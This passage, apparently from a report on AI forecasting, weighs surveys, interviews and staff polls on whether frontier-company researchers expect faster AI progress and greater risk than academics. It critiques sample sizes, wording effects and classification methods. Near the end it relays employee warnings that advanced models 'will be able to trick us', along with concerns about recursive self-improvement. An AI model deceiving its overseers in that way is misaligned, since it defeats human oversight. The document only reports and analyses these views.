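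The teams assigned the versions at random, so the effect should not favour either sector in a large sample, but chance can produce a false gap in a small one. Suppose 60 company researchers answer, and 36 of them get the version with fixed probabilities instead of the expected 30. In 2023 the two versions gave HLMI dates 17 years apart. If that is treated as the difference between two averages, the imbalance alone would make industry's average forecast 1.7 years earlier. An analysis by sector should compare people who answered the same version, then combine the results.

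The definition of the milestone had a worryingly small effect in 2019. Zhang and colleagues asked most respondents about machines that could collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is easier than HLMI, which covers every task. But the combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2060, compared with 2058 for HLMI in the 2016 forecast, reanalysed by the same method.

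Respondents may have ignored the details and given a date for "human-level AI" in general. Or forecasts may have moved later since 2016, with the easier definition offsetting the change. There is some support for the second explanation. The team also asked people from the 2016 survey again, using the original, harder definition, and among the 49 whose answers they could match, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, however, the change was not statistically significant. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that Zhang and colleagues altered many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, so the 2019 results are hard to compare directly with those in the ESPAI series.

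The 2019 survey also differs on risk. The median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2% chance, compared with 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The mean in 2019 was 7%.

Probabilities of extinction are particularly sensitive to wording. In a study by Karger and colleagues, which the ESPAI team discusses, college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. People who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower numbers. A respondent with no such examples may write "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

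Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, but suggest that expertise and training in mathematics would reduce it. They add that people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers, so further thought probably wouldn't make everyone's estimate fall sharply. That is a fair point, but people who are already worried also have more reason to think about the subject.

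AI Impacts has also replied to the complaint that the 5% figure depends on a single question. Everyone who completed the survey was asked twice about outcomes similar to extinction, once in the question about the long-run effects of HLMI and once in one of three direct questions. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for three of these four wordings and 10% for the other.

This shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular phrase. It is a weaker answer to Karger's finding, because none of the four wordings, as published, comes with examples of other small risks. If leaving out such examples inflates the answers, it could do so for all four wordings. The ESPAI figures are therefore better evidence that researchers take the risk seriously than that they think it is 5% rather than 1%.

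This criticism weakens the comparison between the sectors less than it weakens the number itself. Company researchers and academics saw the same wordings, so an effect that raises everyone's answer by a similar amount would not create a gap between them. The wording could hide a gap only if it swayed one sector more than the other, for instance because more researchers in one sector had settled on a number before taking the survey.

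### A panel that answers again and again

Each round of ESPAI surveys a new set of authors, so forecasts can shift between rounds because the respondents are different as well as because people changed their minds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids much of this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. The panel is run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public.

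The panel included 339 experts, and the report found no systematic difference between the groups of experts, including its "industry professionals". This is the closest thing to a recent test of the popular claim that people in industry generally expect faster progress, and it gives the claim little support. If the claim were true, their answers should have leaned consistently toward faster progress across the questions.

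However, LEAP's groups don't correspond exactly to industry and academia. LEAP divides experts largely by profession, so a university economist and a university computer scientist fall into different groups. "Industry professional" is also a much broader category than "employee of a frontier AI company", so if a few frontier staff forecast earlier dates, the group's average could barely change. The finding is decent evidence against a large gap between industry in general and other experts, but it is little evidence either way about OpenAI or Anthropic.

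Selection may also make experts in different groups look more alike than they are. People who agree to answer monthly surveys about AI are probably more interested in forecasting than the average researcher, and perhaps more familiar with what other forecasters think.

A newer wave, from April and May 2026, compares experts as a whole with the public and with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the date by which each group saw a 50% chance that AI would achieve an 80% success rate on software tasks in METR's benchmark that take a human expert eight hours or more.

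| Group | Median year for eight-hour tasks | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

The last column gives the longest tasks that each group expected AI to complete, at the same success rate, by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark on 8 May, so panellists who replied late could take account of a result that earlier ones hadn't seen. AI is advancing fast enough that a two-week difference in when the groups replied could produce a small gap between their forecasts, unrelated to their beliefs about AI.

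Superforecasters are recognized for accurate forecasts about many kinds of events and need not work on AI, yet they gave an earlier date than the experts. A short timeline is therefore not by itself a sign that a forecaster has inside knowledge from a company or wants to promote its interests. On risk, superforecasters and experts have differed far more than industry and academia do in ESPAI. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting study in which the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

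The same 2026 wave produced much later dates for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Those dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, which makes them earlier than dates given without that assumption. If a panellist gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2100, and a 50% chance that an arrival this century would come by 2050, their overall probability of arrival by 2050 is only 40%.

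ESPAI has no such assumption. Its analysts recorded "never" as 100 million years, so people who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive make the overall forecast later. A company researcher's answer in LEAP and a professor's answer in ESPAI could differ for this reason alone.

Experts also disagree far more than the group medians suggest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar reward) by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. The median expert in the same panel thought that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as a "technology of the century". The middle half of experts spanned 51 percentage points on the Millennium Prize question, so learning which group someone belongs to would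 tell you little about their answer.

*Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A commenter compared the post with the full report and argued that it had probably made a significant error in reporting the answers to the scenario question. The two percentages are therefore a poor guide to the experts' own probabilities and a poor basis for comparison with company leaders' forecasts.

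The scenarios would be awkward to compare even without this dispute, because each one combines several developments. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. A panellist who expects the software engineering by 2030 but not the cancer cures has to decide which scenario comes closest. Two panellists who agree about every development could reasonably choose different scenarios, and if one worked for a company and the other for a university, their answers would look like a disagreement between the sectors.

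## Reading surveys that ask for opinions

Opinion surveys ask researchers whether AI will do good, whether its dangers are exaggerated and how quickly companies should build it, often by offering a statement and a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers may have firm views on these questions without ever having tried to estimate when HLMI will arrive, so a positive attitude is not a forecast. In these surveys, company researchers are somewhat more positive about AI than academics, but the differences are small.

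### From an opinion to a forecast

Opinion surveys can reach people who refuse to forecast. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in ESPAI after reading its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Some of the questions told respondents to assume that HLMI would eventually exist, and Dietterich points out that not every AI researcher accepts this. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are.

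It is hard to infer a forecast from an opinion. O'Donovan and her co-workers at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. About 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither. The question included no date and no definition of AGI, so someone who expects it in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2150 could both agree.

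Statements about danger have a similar problem. In 2022, the NLP Community Metasurvey asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. About 36% agreed. Some people would call a 1% chance plausible and others would want 20%, so two respondents who estimate the same probability could give opposite answers.

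Asking whether AI will be good or bad on balance also loses information. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits. If someone in that group has to choose between "positive" and "negative", the answer won't show how large they thought the risks and benefits were.

### Eight points of optimism

The clearest published difference between the sectors comes from a survey of 1,013 AI experts. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 63% of the experts at private companies expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 55% of those at colleges and universities.

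The gap is more likely to be due to chance if few of the experts worked for companies. The figure for all experts was 56%, very close to the university figure, which suggests that company staff were a small part of the sample. If every expert worked at either a university or a company, about one in eight worked at a company. Because the percentages are rounded, that share could be as high as a quarter, and experts in government or at non-profits could change the estimate further.

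If the sample contained 700 academics and 125 company experts, the true gap could plausibly be from −1 to 17 points. With 250 company experts, the range would be 1 to 15 points. The gap is therefore probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 8 points. Mislabelling would tend to make the measured gap smaller than the true one. If 10% of each group were in the wrong sector, the true gap would be about 10 points.

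Even 10 points is small compared with the other differences Pew found. Only 17% of US adults expected a positive effect, compared with 56% of the experts, a gap of 39 points. Male and female experts differed by 27 points.

We can also infer very little about timelines from the answers. One expert quoted by Pew denied that AI was close to human-like general intelligence but called it "a very good product" for raising productivity. This person could expect AI to have a positive effect on the country and still give a very late date for HLMI. Another expert could predict the same positive effect because they expect HLMI in five years and think it will cure diseases.

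Someone who gives a positive answer can still have serious worries. Most of the experts expected AI to be good for the country overall, but 61% expected it to harm elections, and 20% thought it was likely to cause major harm to humans. "Major harm" could mean anything from a wave of fraud to extinction, so the 20% figure isn't comparable with ESPAI's probabilities of catastrophe.

### What worries researchers most

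The UCL survey is larger than Pew's and asks more about specific concerns. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and they analysed 4,260 responses. About 77% came from people at universities or research organisations and the other 23% from people in industry or government, so fewer than 980 came from company researchers.

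The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, about half of ESPAI's, but this counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% of the people invited finished it, and 4.3% are in the final dataset. Respondents were not paid, which may have skewed the sample toward people who already had opinions about AI and society.

Respondents wrote down their biggest worry about AI, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. The table shows three of these worries, along with a question about whether companies should need explicit permission from creators to train AI on their text or images.

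| View | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Most worried about hype | 7% | 4% |
| Most worried about jobs | 9% | 7% |
| Most worried about the environment | 0% | 2% |
| Companies should need explicit permission to use training data | 43% | 47% |

O'Donovan and colleagues used 51 categories. Testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or three "significant" differences even between identical groups, so the two-point difference on jobs deserves little weight. The differences on hype and the environment are more convincing. The team gives a p-value of 0.00002 for each, meaning that chance would produce a difference that large about once in 50,000 surveys if the sectors really agreed. (An unrelated comparison in the same paper has exactly the same p-value, which may be a copying error, but differences of this size would be unlikely in such a large sample anyway.)

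Company researchers mentioned hype more often than academics did. We would expect the opposite if company researchers overwhelmingly thought AGI was inevitable and academics doubted it. Among people who doubted that AGI was inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who thought it was inevitable. Perhaps many of the company researchers were thinking of customers who expect too much from a chatbot.

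Company researchers were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, which fits Pew's finding that they are more optimistic. But similar shares in each sector agreed that most people don't understand the risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

Industry and academia didn't differ significantly in their views on training data. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25% of people in the AI industry would let companies train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public, and that academics agreed with the public. But O'Donovan and colleagues reported that about one in four of all their respondents would allow this. If the figures for industry and for all respondents were both about 25%, the figure for academics can't have been very different.

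The survey's best-known result is that only 3% of respondents named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, as their main worry. The survey asked for only one worry, so a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance might still write "misinformation" because it is already happening. The 3% is therefore compatible with ESPAI's median of 5%. Karanam, a member of the survey team, goes too far in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* by answering the title's question with "our survey suggests not".

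The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the researchers defined their categories. They counted alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1%) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives about 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could go into up to three categories.

O'Donovan and colleagues don't list existential risk among the worries that differed between sectors. But only about 126 people mentioned it, so the comparison would probably have missed a gap of about one percentage point.

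### A gap smaller than its margin of error

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey that focuses on catastrophic risk. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mainly researchers who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 responses. Unusually, Field put AI safety researchers in a separate category, so their answers don't affect the averages for industry and academia.

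Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average for each group on five of them.

| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 2.29 | 2.40 | 3.57 |
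| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

Whether the first row shows that industry is more dismissive of catastrophic risk than academia depends on how many people were in each group. Field doesn't give these numbers next to the averages, but readers can infer them from the reported shares of academics (66.3%), industry staff (16.3%), safety researchers (9.3%) and others (8.1%). No whole number of people out of 111 gives 66.3%, but 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86 give all four shares. The averages for safety researchers all fit a group of seven (1.57 is 11 divided by 7), so one of the eight may have skipped the statements.

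Field also reports that the answers to the first statement had a standard deviation of 1.19, which measures how far individual answers typically fall from the average. From this we can calculate the standard error of each gap, or roughly how much the gap would vary if Field repeated the survey with different people:

- industry minus academics: the gap is 3.57 − 3.27 = 0.30, and its standard error is 1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/57) ≈ 0.36
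- academics minus safety researchers: the gap is 3.27 − 1.57 = 1.70, and its standard error is 1.19 × √(1/7 + 1/57) ≈ 0.48

Statisticians usually want a gap to be about twice its standard error before they treat it as more than chance. The gap between industry researchers and academics is 0.8 times its standard error, while the gap between academics and safety researchers is about 3.6 times.

The true gap between industry and academic researchers could plausibly be anything from −0.4 to 1.0, so this result doesn't show that they agree. A full point is the difference between "neither" and "agree". Field would have needed about 126 people in each group for a gap of 0.30 to be twice its standard error.

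The same calculation for the other eight statements gives no gap between industry staff and academics larger than 1.3 standard errors. The gaps also point in different directions. Industry staff were more inclined to see future AI as a tool without goals, but less inclined to call safety work a waste of time. If they cared less about safety than academics, we would expect them to agree more with both statements.

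Counting the safety researchers as industry staff would reverse the result on catastrophic risk. If all seven worked for companies and Field had classified them that way, the industry average would be 2.90 instead of 3.57, and industry would look less dismissive of catastrophic risk than academia.

The standard error accounts only for chance. Most of the safety researchers came from one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey, so they may not be typical of safety researchers at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. But many people go into safety research because they worry about catastrophic risks, so safety researchers elsewhere are unlikely to think those risks are overstated.

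"Overstated" is also ambiguous because it depends on whose statements the respondent is thinking of. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who gives an AI-caused existential catastrophe a 99% chance, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. A researcher who thinks the chance is 5% could call the risk overstated after listening to Yampolskiy and understated after listening to LeCun. If industry and academic researchers hear different claims about the risk, they could answer differently even when their forecasts are the same.

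Field also asked when we should build AGI, which is a question about preferences. In the industry group, 36%, probably five people, seem to have preferred rapid development. Field gives the number without a percentage sign, but it is probably a percentage because the group had only about 14 members.

### Majorities without a sector

A 2025 AAAI panel surveyed 475 of the association's members. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 76% of them thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling up means training similar models with more data and computing power.

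This 76% covers all the respondents, whoever employed them, so comparing it with the confidence of AI companies doesn't show that academics in particular doubt scaling. Field's third statement, about whether existing methods can produce AGI, allows a rough comparison of the sectors. Industry staff averaged 2.29 and academics 2.40, which means they were almost equally doubtful, industry slightly more so. Fourteen people are too few to settle the matter, and few of them may have worked at a frontier company, but their answers don't suggest that doubt about current methods is limited to universities.

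Someone who doubts scaling may still have a short timeline if they expect a new method to arrive soon. People also disagree about what counts as a "current approach". For example, researchers might disagree about whether a model trained to reason step by step is more scaling or something new.

The AAAI panel also found that 77% of respondents preferred designing AI "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to pursuing AGI directly. This result is less impressive than it sounds because few people would want to be seen rejecting an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. An OpenAI employee could also sincerely choose that option while believing that the company's AGI work already meets the standard.

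Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Like the AAAI percentages, this figure covers everyone who answered.

A survey can find that most AI researchers hold an opinion even when most of those in one sector don't. Suppose 80% of respondents are academics and 20% work for companies, and that 60% of the academics and 35% of the company researchers want a slowdown. Overall, 55% of respondents want one, so a headline saying that most AI researchers want a slowdown would be correct even though most company researchers don't. The overall figure would also be 55% if 55% of each group wanted a slowdown.

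Readers can't infer a respondent's timeline from their support for an AI slowdown. One respondent may want a slowdown because they expect AI to automate research next year, and another because they think companies are wasting electricity on chatbots.

### How far an employer helps in guessing an opinion

There is reasonable evidence that company researchers are more optimistic than academic researchers about AI's overall effect, by about 8 percentage points in Pew's survey, and that they more often think the public worries too much. The two groups also differ by two or three points in how much hype and the environment feature among their main worries. The evidence doesn't establish a difference on how serious catastrophic risk is, whether current methods can produce AGI, or whether companies should need permission to use training data.

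These differences are too small to help much in guessing what an individual thinks. Most of Pew's experts in each sector expected AI to have a positive effect, so "positive" is the best guess for both a company scientist and a professor. Knowing whether someone works on AI safety helps more. In Field's survey, the best guess for an academic's response to the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated is close to neutral, while the best guess for a safety researcher's is between "disagree" and "strongly disagree".

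## Finding out what staff at frontier AI companies expect

A survey can reach hundreds of company researchers and still include almost nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. If one in five respondents to the 2023 ESPAI worked in industry, and one in ten of those worked at a frontier company, the survey included about 56 people from frontier companies. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so about 34 of the 56 would have given dates for HLMI, split between two forms of the question. About six would have answered each question on the intelligence explosion.

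Readers couldn't pick out even those few, because Grace and colleagues report results for industry as a whole. Naming employers would also create a privacy problem, since coworkers might recognise one of six people from their answers. The evidence about frontier staff therefore comes mostly from interviews, a poll Anthropic ran of its own employees, and individuals' statements to the public or journalists.

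### Twenty-five interviews

Field and colleagues sent 182 invitations, which led to 25 interviews in August and September 2025. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, whether companies would release the resulting systems, and how dangerous the process would be.

The groups differed most clearly on the path from current systems to ones that automate AI research. Some interviewees saw a fairly continuous path, while others saw major obstacles.

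| Group | People | View of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Current frontier staff | 7 | Mostly clear |
| Former frontier staff | 4 | Mixed |
| Academics | 9 | Spread out, with several seeing major obstacles |
| Other industry (3) and non-profits (2) | 5 | Mostly major obstacles |

Three of the five people in the last row worked in industry, but as a group the five were closer to the sceptical academics than to the frontier staff. This fits the idea that the real divide is between the frontier companies and everyone else, though three people can't represent the rest of industry. The mixed views of former staff are harder to interpret, because doubters may be more likely to leave, or people may become more doubtful once they stop hearing about progress every day.

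Interviewees offered their own explanations for the split, including direct experience of fast progress at the companies and a culture of scepticism at universities.

Where researchers worked was far from a perfect guide to their views. One professor described improving AI as a huge search over design choices and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A researcher at a frontier company rejected the "all or nothing" picture in which somebody suddenly gets self-improvement working, and expected a much more gradual process.

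### What a clear path leads to

Field and colleagues asked interviewees about AI systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". This is a low bar, adapted from a stricter definition that requires the AI to be able to replace any remote research worker at a leading company. A very good coding assistant might meet the looser definition, so a researcher can see a clear path to such systems without expecting an intelligence explosion.

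Researchers can also see big obstacles and still have short timelines. One PhD student argued that language models couldn't produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because even experts struggle to tell in advance which ideas will matter. Yet the same student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within one or two years, or by about September 2027. Counting this student as an academic with a long timeline would be a mistake.

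Academics expressed more doubt about explosive growth, but many other interviewees also had doubts. Sixteen of the 25 transcripts contain doubts about it on technical grounds. At least two of those 16 must come from current or former frontier researchers, because only 14 interviewees were from other groups (nine academics and five people from non-profits and other industry). Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

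Agreement about danger was wider, with 20 of the 25 interviewees identifying the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only five didn't, so at least four of the nine academics must have. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that faster AI research would amplify every other danger from AI. The worry that society wouldn't adapt in time came up in 17. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though a larger group, mostly academics, weren't very worried about it.

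These answers rank one risk against others but give no estimate of how large any of them is. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe could still say that most of that 1% comes from automated research. So the 20 out of 25 figure can't be compared with ESPAI's median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction.

### Who was interviewed and who read the transcripts

The interviewees had probably thought about the subject far more than their colleagues had. Field and colleagues found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and eight through related conference workshops. The other ten came through professional connections and recommendations from earlier interviewees. The team asked for recommendations of people who might disagree, but the professional connections came from MATS, an AI safety training programme that also funded the study, so the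 frontier staff may have been unusually interested in safety.

This could bias the comparison in either direction. The true gap is wider if ordinary academics find the idea sillier than these nine did, and narrower if ordinary frontier engineers are less convinced than people with friends in AI safety.

The groups also differed in seniority. Five of the nine academics were PhD students, one of them in a neighbouring field, and three were professors. All the current and former frontier staff were research scientists.

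The study's list of frontier companies includes no Chinese firms, and a professor in China told the interviewers that Chinese AI companies care about applications and making money, not about AI taking over the world. If that is right, the optimism about automating research may be concentrated in a few American and British offices rather than shared by everyone who trains a leading model.

Chance could explain a fairly large difference between groups this small. For example, if six of seven frontier staff and four of nine academics had seen a clear path, the gap would be 41 percentage points. Even if the two groups really held the same views, about one study in seven would show a gap at least that large.

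Field read the transcripts of the 25 conversations and drew up the themes alone, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have agreed. For the charts, including the one comparing views of the path, the team had Anthropic's model Claude read each anonymised transcript and classify the person's position.

The sample prompt in the paper gave Claude the interviewee's type of organisation, which could have biased the classifications. If Claude tends to associate academics with scepticism, it might classify an ambiguous academic as a sceptic and an equally ambiguous OpenAI researcher as a believer. That would exaggerate the difference that the charts were supposed to measure. The sample concerns a different question, whether companies will release their research systems, but the team adapted similar prompts for the other charts. Running the classification again without the organisation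 type would take little work and would show whether it affected the results.

The counts for that question also need care. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected advanced systems to be increasingly reserved for companies or governments. In the results section, ten of the 20 people who clearly addressed the issue expected companies to keep such systems internal. The two descriptions differ slightly, and six more people gave nuanced answers, but the gap shows how much a count can depend on how someone sorts the transcripts.

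The interviews are good evidence that the people who build frontier models discuss automated research as a practical matter, and that some academics see obstacles that these developers don't. They don't provide an average forecast date for either group or a reliable estimate of how far apart the groups' forecasts are.

### Anthropic asks its staff

A much larger set of answers comes from one company, Anthropic. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anybody used AI that way.

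*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports that Anthropic polled its staff from 9 to 12 August 2026 and received 1,334 replies from all departments. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults that month through an online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Anthropic did not weight the staff answers, and the research team stresses that these answers are not company forecasts.

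The 91% figure covers "all departments", including people in jobs such as sales and law, who may know little more about training models than an interested outsider. Their views are still of some interest, but it would be wrong to quote the figure as the judgement of Anthropic's scientists.

Members of the public could also answer "don't know", which staff could not, although staff could skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the team left them out of the percentages. If the same range applies to the Nobel question, 31–34% of all the adults asked said yes. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the public figure rose from 39% to 44%. These differences are much too small to account for the gap of around 50 points between staff and the public.

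The bigger problem is that the survey has no academic group. If computer science professors would have said 85%, nearly all of the gap would be between people who know a lot about AI and people who don't. If they would have said 45%, the gap would mostly be between Anthropic and everyone else.

Professors would probably be well above the public, as the experts Pew Research Center surveyed were. But Pew asked a different question, whether AI would be good for the country, so the 13-point difference between its 39-point gap and Anthropic's 52-point gap doesn't measure the effect of working at Anthropic.

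Staff were also far more likely than US workers to expect AI to be able to do most of their work. More than half thought that by 2030 it would be able to do at least 80% of what they currently do, compared with 5% of US workers. On average, staff put the share at 75%, while US workers put it at 28%. These answers partly reflect people's jobs. A programmer and a roofer who agree about AI should still give different numbers, and programmers make up a much larger share of Anthropic's staff than of the US workforce.

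The question was about current work, so a high number isn't a forecast of FAOL either. Someone who expects to hand over 80% of their current work to AI may also expect to spend their days on new work that AI can't do.

Sacher and colleagues also found that both staff and US workers who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that this link was similar in the two groups. So the groups seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and less about what would follow.

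The researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to estimate US economic growth in 2030. The median employee's answers implied growth of 17.1%, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. Neither group forecast those rates directly. Even 5.4% is about twice the normal US growth rate, and it came from people who mostly doubted that AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by then. This suggests that the model turns fairly modest expectations into rapid growth, and that 17.1% should not be quoted as what Anthropic's staff believe.

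### Dates that have not arrived

According to The Information, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in 2025 that the company would have AI doing research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the intern goal and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

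It is unclear how confident anyone at OpenAI is about March 2028. The Information called it a prediction, OpenAI writes about it as a goal, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reported that the company "hopes" to achieve it. A goal doesn't imply a particular probability, since a manager might set one with a 40% chance of success to motivate people, or one with a 90% chance because missing it would be embarrassing. Unlike an ESPAI respondent who names 2028 as the year with a 50% chance, OpenAI hasn't stated a probability.

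The target is also vague. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, but doesn't specify how much of a human researcher's job the system must do, or how well. The company judged the intern goal by its own measurements and will presumably do the same in 2028. Outsiders who want to score the forecast should write down a test now, such as whether the system can take a research question from first idea to finished result without a person fixing its mistakes.

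OpenAI's date isn't especially early. Lifland and colleagues expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, a much more demanding milestone than OpenAI's system, which would still need supervision.

Individual staff have made forecasts that will be easier to check. One frontier researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues planned around METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. The researcher assumed that this length would keep doubling about every four months and guessed that reaching 40-hour tasks would take another five doublings. That would take about 20 months from the time of the interviews, until April or May 2027. This is only one person's working assumption, but it can be checked against METR's measurements, while there is no comparable measure for "an automated AI researcher".

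The expectations of Anthropic's staff can be checked at the end of 2030. Scoring the Nobel question will take some judgement, because people can disagree about whether a discovery deserves a Nobel Prize and how much of it was the AI's work. The question about current work will be even harder to score unless Anthropic has kept a record of what each respondent was doing in August 2026.

### Staff who put the risk high

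Some employees of frontier AI companies have stated their fears under their own names. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a September 2026 Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, describes video interviews collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded" and that nobody knew whether the result would be a cure for cancer or everyone's death.

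Nanda's number is fairly ordinary among AI researchers, though it sounds shocking from someone at a leading AI company. The middle half of the answers to ESPAI's first extinction question spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents must have said 19% or more. A professor who said "at least 10%" would fit within that range.

Palisade was also looking for people who were worried, and some of those it found work on safety. Ceron Uribe works on alignment, and Nanda is known for research on what happens inside AI models, which many people pursue for safety reasons. Safety researchers were also the most worried group in Field's survey. The videos show that some people at frontier companies hold these views and say so publicly, but not how common the views are among their colleagues.

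The employees in the videos insisted that their concern was sincere and not marketing. This is plausible, because they also criticised their employers on camera for celebrating people who build new models more than people who urge caution. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried about...* (Huo, 2026) reports a similar complaint from researchers who told the US broadcaster NPR that the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind.

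Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) relays anonymous accounts from a November 2026 Axios story. It attributes the story's claims to more than two dozen OpenAI and Anthropic employees. One researcher warned that if companies keep making models smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, describes the same story more cautiously: more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believe their most capable internal models can be safely released. These sources may include former employees, advisers or investors, so "many employees" is their impression of what employees think. ESPAI gives us reason to doubt how well even researchers judge their colleagues' views.

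Even if all two dozen people were employees, they would amount to less than 2% of the 1,334 who replied to Anthropic's staff poll alone. The story is good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies. A staff poll on whether the newest model is safe to release would show which view more employees hold.

### Leaders and researchers

Novara Media reports that some of the sources in the Axios story said executives were out of touch with the size of the risks. In 2025, one frontier researcher had told Field and colleagues nearly the opposite, that leaders knew about the worries, raised them unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. The accounts come from different people, more than a year apart, and possibly from different companies, so both could easily be true.

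The companies' leaders don't deny the danger, at least in public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September 2026 urging the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, quickly agreed, according to The Jerusalem Post. Both companies launched new models the same month, though OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and is now at a non-profit, complained that the companies took pacing to mean "don't speed up a lot", when they should simply slow down.

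Irving and the chief executives disagree here about what to do, and they could disagree even if they all gave the same probability of catastrophe and the same date for automated research. Irving thinks a company should slow down on its own, and accuses the companies of exaggerating how much the problem depends on everyone acting together.

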